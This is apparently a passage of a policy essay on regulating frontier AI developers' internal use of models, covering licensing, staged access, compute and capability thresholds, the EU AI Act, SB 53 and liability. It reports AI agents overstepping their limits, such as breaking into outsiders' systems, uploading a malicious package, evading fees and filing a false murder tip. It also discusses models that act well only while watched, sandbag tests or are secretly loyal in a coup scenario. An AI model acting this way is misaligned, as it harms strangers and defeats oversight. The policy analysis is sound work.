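Regulators could reduce this discretion by comparing each version with the last one that somebody assessed, as in annawang's design for a waiting period, so that small changes add up. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of every modification, and that a new assessment begin when a model takes on a new high-stakes use or when a pattern of incidents appears. Under the 2026 biology policy, researchers must state in writing whether their work could produce a dangerous outcome, and the review body may audit a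 random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An auditor could check a company's claims of "no material change" in the same way.

### Licensing the developer

A government that cannot list a model's hazards in advance could instead decide which developers are fit to build it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something close to this. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment before each run, covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval for each run, as is required for certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. Only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips to train such models.

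Belfield would use training compute to decide which runs to cover, because people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. He acknowledges that the scheme would be much less compelling if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less compute.

Approving each training run relies on a forecast, with the same difficulty as any other. If Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's expected abilities before training, it might well have written that the model would be better at programming, and a regulator would have had little reason to object. The company's readiness is easier to judge in advance. An inspector can check whether it protects its model weights, records what its models do, can shut a model down quickly, and has staff with the authority to order a shutdown. These precautions are useful whichever hazard appears.

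The new biology policy already requires some preparations before anyone knows which experiment will need them. An institution whose research may produce a dangerous outcome must have a review committee of at least five experts before it can propose that research, and it must train its researchers every year to recognise such outcomes.

Safety engineers have a related reason to look at the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in Britain in 1965, the argument covers a system from early development until it goes out of service. AI safety cases tend to focus on deployment and to argue that a model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines,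 which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and for which tests are only one part of the safety argument.

Their criticism is fair, but engineers choose most of an engine's properties deliberately. AI developers can also make careful decisions, such as changing the training to limit knowledge of biological weapons, but they have less control over a skill like hacking, which comes with the programming ability they want. Even a very careful company can therefore produce a model with a dangerous skill, and licensing the company does not settle what to do with that model. A licence does add a penalty, because a developer that concealed an unexpected result could lose permission to train large models, much as a biologist can lose federal funding.

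### Testing before staff use the model

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic took a step towards METR's recommendation of testing before widespread internal use. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable overall, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access. The review looked for behaviour that might damage the company's own systems. Even when specific abilities are hard to predict, a large jump in overall capability is a good reason to look for skills that nobody planned.

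The model passed, and staff began using it. Anthropic later reported that early versions had taken some problematic actions, and that internal use had revealed problems in its safety processes. This counts against a one-day review, although the review could have caught a model that caused damage frequently. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably escape a test of 1,000 tasks, but would appear about ten times a day if staff gave the model 100,000 tasks daily. Carlini and colleagues say their work on hacking skills covered roughly the month before the announcement, so much of it seems to have taken place after internal use began. If Anthropic had tested the model for longer before internal use, it would have understood sooner what its employees were using.

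Tests can also cause harm themselves, as Castle Bravo did. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against outsiders. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

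Testers therefore have to trade safety against realism. A model in a sealed environment can do little damage, but it may fail at tasks it could manage with the internet, or may detect signs that the setting is artificial and that it is being tested. A realistic environment gives better evidence but also more opportunity for harm. Testing before internal use is worth requiring because it can stop a dangerous model early, but passing should not be enough to give a model unrestricted access to the company's systems.

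### Raising access in steps

Operators bring a new nuclear power station to full power in stages. They load the fuel, start a chain reaction at very low power and measure how the reactor responds. They then raise the power, typically pausing near 25, 50, 75 and 100% to compare their measurements with the designers' predictions. If the results differ too much, they find out why before going higher. US regulators have sometimes initially licensed a new plant for only 5% of its full power.

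A company could introduce a new model to its staff in a similar way:

1. A small team tests the model on isolated computers and writes down what it expects the model to be able to do.
2. A few dozen employees use it for ordinary tasks, with every action recorded and no access to training code or weights.
3. All staff may use it for ordinary work, but it needs a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.
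4. Researchers may use it to develop new models, with permissions that grow as the evidence does.

At each step the company would compare the model's abilities with its forecast, and a large surprise in either direction would stop the process. Mythos Preview would have caused a stop, because its gains were above the trend Anthropic had observed in earlier models. A forecast can be useful without naming every hazard, because if a model is much better than expected at programming, the forecasts of its other skills were probably wrong too.

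Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview outside the company, giving it first to selected organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before similar models became widely available. The *System Card* describes a one-day review followed by widespread use inside the company.

Expanding internal access to a model in stages limits the damage from an unexpected hazard more reliably than it reveals the hazard. If the model turns out to be good at writing exploits, it is better for 30 people to have access than 3,000 when the company discovers this. Some hazards appear only at scale, for instance when many copies of the model work together, so the early stages would miss them. Staged access also offers no protection once someone has stolen a copy of the model.

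The comparison with reactors is weakest for a model that might deceive its users. Designers understand a reactor's physics well enough to predict its behaviour at 25% power from its behaviour at 5%. A model that recognises an early stage as a trial could behave well until it had more access, so good behaviour with few permissions is weak evidence of how it would behave with many. The company would have to keep monitoring the model closely after the last stage and be ready to take permissions away.

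Each pause also delays research and may let rivals catch up, so a company has a reason to call a new stage an extension of the previous one. Reactor operators are less able to do this because their instruments measure how much power the plant produces. For a model, the nearest equivalents are the number of people using it, the permissions it holds and the computing power used to run it. A company can record all of these, but somebody still has to decide how much of each makes a new stage.

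## Where does research end and use begin without a material to measure?

A chemical company loses its research exemption if it makes more of a substance than its research needs or uses any of it for a commercial purpose other than research. Both leave evidence. Suppose a company makes 5 kilograms of a new solvent, its chemists use 3 kilograms in experiments, and its factory uses the other 2 to clean machinery. An inspector can compare the production records with the laboratory's and see that 2 kilograms did not go to research.

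Neither test works well for an AI model. Staff do not use up the weights, however many requests they make, and a single answer can serve two purposes at once. If a model rewrites a slow data-processing program that both a product and the next training run depend on, the new code does routine work and also helps build the model's successor. Kwon and Casper write that the company can call such a system R&D while it functions as an operational tool.

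Copying the chemical rule would also exempt the wrong activity. The Toxic Substances Control Act exempts research on the new chemical "or another substance", including research to develop a product. An equivalent AI rule would exempt using one model to develop the next. The broad chemical exemption does limited harm because a company may make only small quantities, but internal use of a model has no such limit.

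### One model's first ninety days

A hypothetical developer has offices in California and Dublin and earns $2 billion a year. It used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model called Heron, which it never sells.

- **Day 1:** Ten researchers in California start testing Heron on isolated computers.
- **Day 5:** Heron scores just below an agreed limit on a set of capability tests.
- **Day 10:** A researcher asks Heron to fix some slow code and copies the answer into the program that will train the next model.
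- **Day 31:** Three hundred engineers in California start using Heron for everyday coding. It can read the company's code, and a person approves each change.
- **Day 40:** With better tools but the same weights, Heron scores above the limit.
- **Day 61:** All staff can use Heron, including those in Dublin. Copies of it work around the clock and can launch training runs without asking.
- **Day 75:** Researchers finish retraining Heron by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. This takes another 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

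Heron is a research subject on day 1 and a working tool by day 90, but no single event marks the change.

### What US laws say about internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so the developer never deploys Heron. But both laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

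Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many systems it connects to or how far the company relies on it. Heron's developer could call the 300 engineers' use a pilot and delay the review until day 61 or later.

Kwon and Casper treat wide use, which has no definition, as the threshold for regulating internal use. This is slightly too broad, because the duties to explain how the company manages risks from internal use and to send regulators regular summaries have no minimum amount of use. The missing definition mainly weakens the one review that should happen before a model goes into wide use. A legislature could fix this by setting the number of users that counts as wide use, or by requiring the review before any use in AI R&D.

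New York's law is also limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so it would not cover Heron unless someone built or ran part of it there.

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, has a different gap. It would require developers of advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce to give the government code, training data and weights on request. This could include a company that builds a model only to automate its own research. But the bill enforces the duty by barring noncompliant companies from deploying their models, and it defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would not affect a company that never plans to release Heron. The select agent rules avoid this problem because they apply to possession.

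### Own use under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software that lets people use it. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that these words can cover a system that a developer builds for its own staff. The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users work for the developer.

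On this reading, the Act covers Heron by day 61, when the Dublin staff get access. Coverage on day 31 is less certain, because all the users are still in California. Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The Act also covers systems whose output people use in the Union, so code that Heron writes in California for the Dublin office might be enough to bring it under the Act.

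Covering Heron as a system would achieve little, however. The Act's main duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not ordinary coding assistance. Its duties on severe risks from frontier AI fall on providers of general-purpose models, and the Act applies to these models only when a company places them on the market.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows this gap. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff usually need an interface and tools to work with a model, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most models companies use internally would be covered. Pistillo adds that European Commission guidelines list use for "internal processes" among the examples of placing a model on the market.

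But the recital then excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Heron's one repair on day 10 was helpful but hardly essential. By day 90 the company may be unable to maintain its products without Heron. Applying the exception therefore means asking whether the company could manage without Heron, which is no easier for an outsider to answer than whether Heron is still in research.

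The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company markets it or puts it into service, which fits Heron's first nine days well. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model trained to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would probably qualify. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used to speed up commercial development would not qualify, because the Act treats such use as product-oriented research.

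The European exclusion therefore fits AI better than the chemical exemption does. Both require research to be the only purpose, but the chemical rule counts product development as research. Kwon and Casper read the Act to mean that a company could not claim the scientific exclusion for a model used to build its commercial successor.

Pistillo thinks the provisions are consistent, with research before internal use falling outside the Act, internal use falling inside it, and only a narrow exception for science. This reading is sensible, but he acknowledges that the Act does not clearly state that it covers internal use. Companies that plan to sell a model in Europe have less room for argument, because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the model's risks before it reaches the market.

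The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Whether the Act applies may depend on how OpenAI was using that model, although the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way. If OpenAI was only testing it, Article 2(8) might exclude the activity, but that exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If staff were already using the model in their work, the case for applying the Act is stronger.

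### Training compute as a substitute for material

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a material that an inspector can measure. Developers plan it before training starts, and the chips and electricity it requires leave records. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 20,000 such chips would take about 58 days.

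The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded this threshold. A legal note on JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These forecasts assumed that developers would keep using more computation.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is a reason to doubt that the threshold would keep up with the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, so the models were not below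 the threshold merely because the company had left out part of the work. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models could still be above the threshold, because the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

The disclosure matters because SB 53 applies most of its duties only to models above the threshold, from companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. One large model can therefore bring a company under the law, but the duties on internal use still don't cover its smaller models, even if one of them is the most capable for some purpose. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*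 (2026).

McCandlish said Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it had recommended 10²⁵. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Heron passes that level during its original training.

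Lowering the threshold helps for a limited time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. At that rate, a threshold one-tenth as high would stay useful about two years longer. If AI speeds up the search for better methods, the extra time would be shorter.

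California cannot adjust its figure quickly. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis. The legislature would then have to pass an amendment.

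### How should a law count later training?

A threshold also needs a rule for models that developers keep training. SB 53 adds the computing used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and reinforcement learning to that used in the original training run. Heron's retraining raises its total from 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so it becomes a frontier model around day 75. By then, the whole staff has been using it for two weeks. New York's law has the same threshold and closely follows California's provisions on internal use.

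Counting the total prevents a company from avoiding the law by splitting training into stages. An earlier Californian bill instead counted a fine-tuned model if the developer had started from a model already covered and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, according to a separate California State Assembly analysis. Heron's retraining was large enough, but the original Heron was too small to be covered, so this clause would not have applied.

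The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used for training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. Suppose Heron's developer uses a much larger model to write millions of worked solutions, then trains a small model on them. The small model's European total includes the computation used to write the solutions, but not the computation used to train the larger model. California's wording counts training and changes to an existing model but does not mention generating data. Under that wording, the small model could gain much of the larger one's skill and still be well below 10²⁶ operations.

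The New York legislature tried to deal with this in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Such a clause covers models based on their origin as well as their size. The select agent list similarly includes genetic material that can produce a listed virus.

### Computation spent running the model

Training compute shows how much work went into a model but not whether anyone uses it. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead begin when the total computation spent running a model passes a limit. Processing one token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. If Heron uses 200 billion weights per token, each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. Its use might grow as follows:

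| Period | Tokens a day | Operations a day | Total by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 1 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Days 31–60 | 50 billion | 2 × 10²² | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| Days 61–90 | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

Heron would pass a limit of 10²³ operations on day 35, 10²⁴ on day 61 and 10²⁵ on day 84. Internal use often grows so quickly that a regulator who set the limit ten times too high would be only a few weeks late.

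A company could keep the necessary records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computation in chip-hours, with details such as the user, the model and the type of work. Running models internally would be a separate category. They estimate that with additional auditing, the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

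Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a limit of this kind may not track risk closely. Heron could do something dangerous in its first hour. The limit would also discourage thorough testing, because a safety team that runs Heron thousands of times to find a rare fault would use up the allowance. Exempting safety tests would help, but the company would again have to distinguish them from other uses.

### Capability scores

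Regulators care about computation mainly because it roughly indicates what a model can do, so they might measure ability directly. A law could apply to any model that scores above a certain level on a scale such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, including an efficient model trained with little computation. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

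But Heron's score passed the limit on day 40 because staff gave it better tools, without any change to its weights. A company that wanted to delay regulation could test with poor tools or train the model to do badly on the tests. Saturated benchmarks are also a problem.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which depends less on the choice of test questions. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −log p, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to pass each one until they can monitor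 and understand their models well enough.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considered perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. But Kaplan notes that loss, from which perplexity is calculated, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Heron's retraining on day 75 might therefore make it far better at hacking or research without changing its pretraining loss.

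Scores have an advantage over rules based on release because a company can measure a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Kaplan's charts include models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

### What the model does and what it can reach

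A regulator could also look at the work a model does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models as those that perform "privileged tasks", which materially shape a company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. It lists six: AI R&D, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

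This definition is broader than the one Stix and colleagues use because it includes models that the company also sells. Charnock and colleagues call models that outsiders cannot use "unreleased models" and treat them as a related but separate problem. Outsiders may find it especially hard to judge what such a model could do if someone stole it.

Because safety research and evaluation are listed as privileged, a company also cannot escape the definition by relabelling capability research as safety work. The company must still judge whether a task "materially" shapes its research. Heron's repair to the training code on day 10 probably qualifies, even though it was one answer to one person.

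Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would probably ignore that repair. They want to limit the computation that companies use to improve AI, so they treat tasks that need little computation as negligible. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. Their approach suits a limit on total effort better than a safety review, because a single repair that needs little computation could make a training run much faster or insert a flaw into the next model.

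Permissions are easier to check than tasks. Kwon and Casper mention access that outside users never get, such as reading a company's private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs. The company's software has to record who has these permissions to enforce them. A rule could require a review before a model gains any of them, whether or not it later uses them, much as the select agent rules require one before a person gains access.

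A permissions rule would take effect for Heron on day 31, when it can read the company's code, and again on day 61, when it can launch training runs. The rule would miss the use on day 10, because the researcher copied the answer by hand. It would also do little about a model that gives people persuasive but harmful advice. Even so, permissions largely determine how much damage a model can do before anyone notices, so they are a good basis for the strictest checks.

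### When each boundary would apply

Company size is the simplest boundary, because accountants already measure revenue. SB 53 sets its limit at $500 million in annual revenue, which Heron's developer easily exceeds. This exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a start-up that has no sales and trains a dangerous model with billions from investors. Company size also only shows which companies to regulate, not when a particular model needs attention.

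The table shows when each boundary would take effect for Heron if a law used that boundary alone:

| Boundary | When it takes effect | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Before training | Accounts |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ | During training | Computing records |
| First privileged task | Day 10 | The company's description of the task |
| Access to company code | Day 31 | Access records |
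| "Extensive" internal use | Day 31 or later | The company's judgement |
| Running compute above 10²³ | Day 35 | Usage records |
| Capability score | Day 40, or day 5 with better tools | Tests |
| Own use in the EU | Day 61, possibly earlier | Interpretation of the AI Act |
| Permission to launch training runs | Day 61 | Access records |
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Around day 75 | Computing records |
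| Release outside the company | Never | Public availability |

Two of the latest dates for the start of use are based on thresholds US legislators have chosen, 10²⁶ operations and release. The earlier boundaries would also cover many harmless models, so requiring a full safety review at each boundary would be wasteful. For example, even a small program that suggests the next word of code performs a privileged task.

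A law can set different boundaries for different duties. Revenue or a low compute threshold could decide which companies must secure their weights and keep records, since these duties need to start before anyone knows what the model can do. A privileged task could require a short report, which takes little effort if the task turns out to be trivial. New permissions could require a review in advance. A limit on the compute used to run a model could then cover models that developers have called experiments for too long, with extra allowance for tests on isolated computers.

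Under that arrangement, Heron's developer would protect the weights from the start of training and report the repair on day 10. It would need to complete one review before the 300 engineers started work and another before Heron could launch training runs. If the developer called the engineers' work a trial and skipped the first review, the usage records would show within five days that Heron had passed the limit.

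## Who is put at risk, and who can speak for them?

A law on internal use must specify whom it protects and when its duties begin. The older regimes for hazardous research can protect exposed people in advance because officials often know who they are. But most people who could be harmed by an AI company's internal models have no connection with the company.

### What exposed people receive under the older rules

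| Exposed people | How officials or companies find them | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists who work with a new substance | The company employs them | Warnings about health risks the company suspects |
| People exposed in a chemical's market test | The company estimates their number for EPA | A limit on how many people the test may expose |
| Patients in a trial of a medical device | They enrol | An explanation of the risks and the right to refuse |
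| Neighbours of a nuclear power station | They live within about 10 miles | Alerts and evacuation plans |

Patients have the most say. In US device trials, researchers must tell them the foreseeable risks and the alternatives. For riskier studies, researchers must also say whether an injured patient would get treatment or compensation. Patients may leave at any time. Before the study starts, it must be approved by a review board of at least five people, including someone from outside the institution and someone who is not a scientist.

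Researchers cannot ask a person in cardiac arrest for consent, so emergency trials can go ahead without it under stricter conditions. The researchers must consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place, and publish the trial's plans and risks beforehand and its results afterwards. These rules are the closest older model for protecting people whom nobody can ask individually.

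Reactor neighbours do not give individual consent either, but their local governments help to write and rehearse the emergency plan, which can give them real power. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that people could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant and refused to take part in the plan. The owner tested the plant at low power but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had run commercially.

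### Whom internal AI use exposes

A developer could easily warn its own staff, but the people most at risk are outside the company. An agent doing a task for the company may access a stranger's website or database. A thief could use a stolen model to attack a hospital that has never dealt with the developer. Citizens could also suffer if an internal model gave one company outsized economic or political power, even without breaking into any system.

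AI agents have already reached strangers' systems, but harm from a stolen frontier model, or from a company that has become too powerful, is still a forecast.

The most serious cases at Anthropic came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One of the models was an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

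Android Authority reports that Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into an outsider's working database, which held several hundred rows of data. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry from which programmers download Python code. The package stayed online for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. That search missed the fourth, a January 2026 incident that the company discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, so any single run is very unlikely to hurt a stranger, but a company that runs models hundreds of millions of times should still expect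 some victims.

### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour, some of it on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool.

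Some of this happened during ordinary research. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a statistics project in which Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. In another case, Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used the script to read its own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

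The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic already sold. On 18 July 2026, it was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

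Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives those dates, but Anthropic's report says it shared the finding on 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026). Their website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator had seen it.

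Anthropic described the impact of the October cases as minimal. That seems fair for this one, but only because the police's spam filter caught the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted hours of work or drawn attention to an innocent person.

Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing its training and moving internal agents onto centrally managed computers. It tested new blocking software on the cases in the report, and the software stopped all of them. That is good evidence that the software works on those cases, but weaker evidence that it would stop actions nobody has seen yet.

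Anthropic chose to run example tasks on live websites, so it could have asked the owners for consent first or used copies instead. Applicants for a pesticide permit have to name the owners of the land where they will spray. A similar rule could require an AI company to get a site owner's permission before an automated test submits anything to a live site, while still letting its models read public pages freely. This rule would not have helped with the cybersecurity tests, because the company did not know that those models were online.

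### Faraway victims of older hazards

Dangerous research has harmed distant strangers before. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from about 1950 spread around the world. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because a virus circulating naturally for that long would have changed much more. No one could have listed its victims in advance, and no one compensated them.

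English courts have also had to decide which distant victims can claim. In 1965 auctioneers sued a research institute at Pirbright, alleging that foot-and-mouth virus had escaped and closed the cattle markets where they worked. The judge assumed that the institute had been careless, but ruled that it owed a duty only to people whose property the virus had damaged, such as the owners of infected cattle. The auctioneers had lost only income, so their claim failed. In 2009 a court took the same approach to farmers with healthy animals who sued over movement restrictions after another outbreak linked to Pirbright.

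Internal AI use and hazardous research can both harm people who are widely scattered, but they differ more clearly in how people discover the harm. When a virus makes people sick, they go to doctors, and laboratories can compare the virus with known strains. Workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. By contrast, a false tip from an AI model looks like one from a person, and a hacked company may never learn who broke in.

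Unlike a laboratory that has lost a virus, an AI developer may have a complete record of what its model did. It can often identify afterwards which outsiders were affected, as Anthropic did when it notified the affected organisations. A duty to search those records and tell the victims would therefore work better for AI agents than for pathogens, as long as the model runs on the developer's computers. If someone has stolen the model, the records of what it does are on the thief's machines.

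### When one company becomes too powerful

Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use internal AI to accumulate power without outsiders noticing, and eventually threaten democratic institutions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. If AI could do their work, a few people with exclusive access to the best models would no longer need them. Those few might also make a model secretly loyal to themselves, and it could pass that loyalty on to the models it helps to build.

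Some of the conditions for a seizure of power exist. Developers' internal models are ahead of their public ones, and those models do a growing share of AI R&D. But seizing power also requires control of weapons, money or institutions, and rival developers have strong models too. A seizure is much more plausible if one company gains a long lead, so it is hard to put a probability on the danger now.

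The older regimes offer little help because they treat harm as injury, illness or damage to property or the environment. A warning label or an insurance payment would do nothing for a citizen whose vote no longer mattered. Some safety measures could make the problem worse. A rule that keeps the most capable models from the public but lets the developer use them protects people from misuse by outsiders, but it also gives the developer an advantage nobody else has. Such a rule needs to come with limits on what the developer may do with those models, and officials outside the company need to know the models exist.

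### Laws and emergency plans

Legislators can act for people who do not know that they are in danger, without any individual first having to prove a loss. They are also the natural representatives of citizens in a dispute over how much power a company may hold. As of November 2026, Congress had stopped short of regulating AI, but Swenson (2026) notes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that this may change now that Democrats have won control.

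A national legislature represents only its own country. OpenAI's agents have broken into Australian government websites, and Australians have no vote on American AI law. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to notify other countries that could be affected. A similar treaty for AI could at least ensure that foreign victims hear about an incident, though governments would first have to learn of it from the company.

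An AI company cannot base its emergency plan on a circle on a map, as a power station does, but it could plan around the organisations able to stop an attack from spreading. When Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, the people to call were those running the Python registry, who could remove the package and try to warn whoever had downloaded it. A plan could list such contacts at software registries, cloud providers, banks, hospitals and police forces, and the company could rehearse it with them.

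These plans would work best for attacks that somebody notices quickly. The Python package was online for about an hour, whereas the false tip went unnoticed for 72 days. If a model is stolen, a plan can do little except prepare likely targets for an attack. Governments would have to help with this, because a developer has no authority to direct hospitals and doesn't know which ones are vulnerable.

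### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets victims claim compensation after the event, and the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to take care. It achieves little for minor incidents. The false tip cost the police almost nothing, so a lawsuit would cost far more than it could recover. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that point.

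Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts judging a smaller accident also charge the company for the larger risk. Suppose an accident had a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the company could pay at most $100 billion. The other $900 billion would go unpaid. The court would multiply that amount by the chance of catastrophe and add the result, $9 million, to the ordinary damages.

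This would make companies pay for near misses while they can still afford to. But nobody can estimate the one-in-100,000 chance well, and a court that chose one in a million instead would add only $900,000. US courts also generally reserve damages beyond the victim's loss for seriously wrongful conduct, so legislators would probably have to change the law.

Compulsory insurance would make sure that money is available. The US precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. It now works in layers:

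1. The operator of a large power reactor buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million for each one. With about 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $15 billion.
3. If that is not enough, Congress decides what to do. The operators' liability ends at the limit.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers opened a local office and paid the living costs of families who had left. People who blamed the accident for later illnesses had much less success, because they could not prove that they had received enough radiation to cause them. People harmed by an AI model would also struggle to prove what caused the harm. A law could require courts to presume that a developer's model caused the damage if the developer had failed to keep records that would show whether it did.

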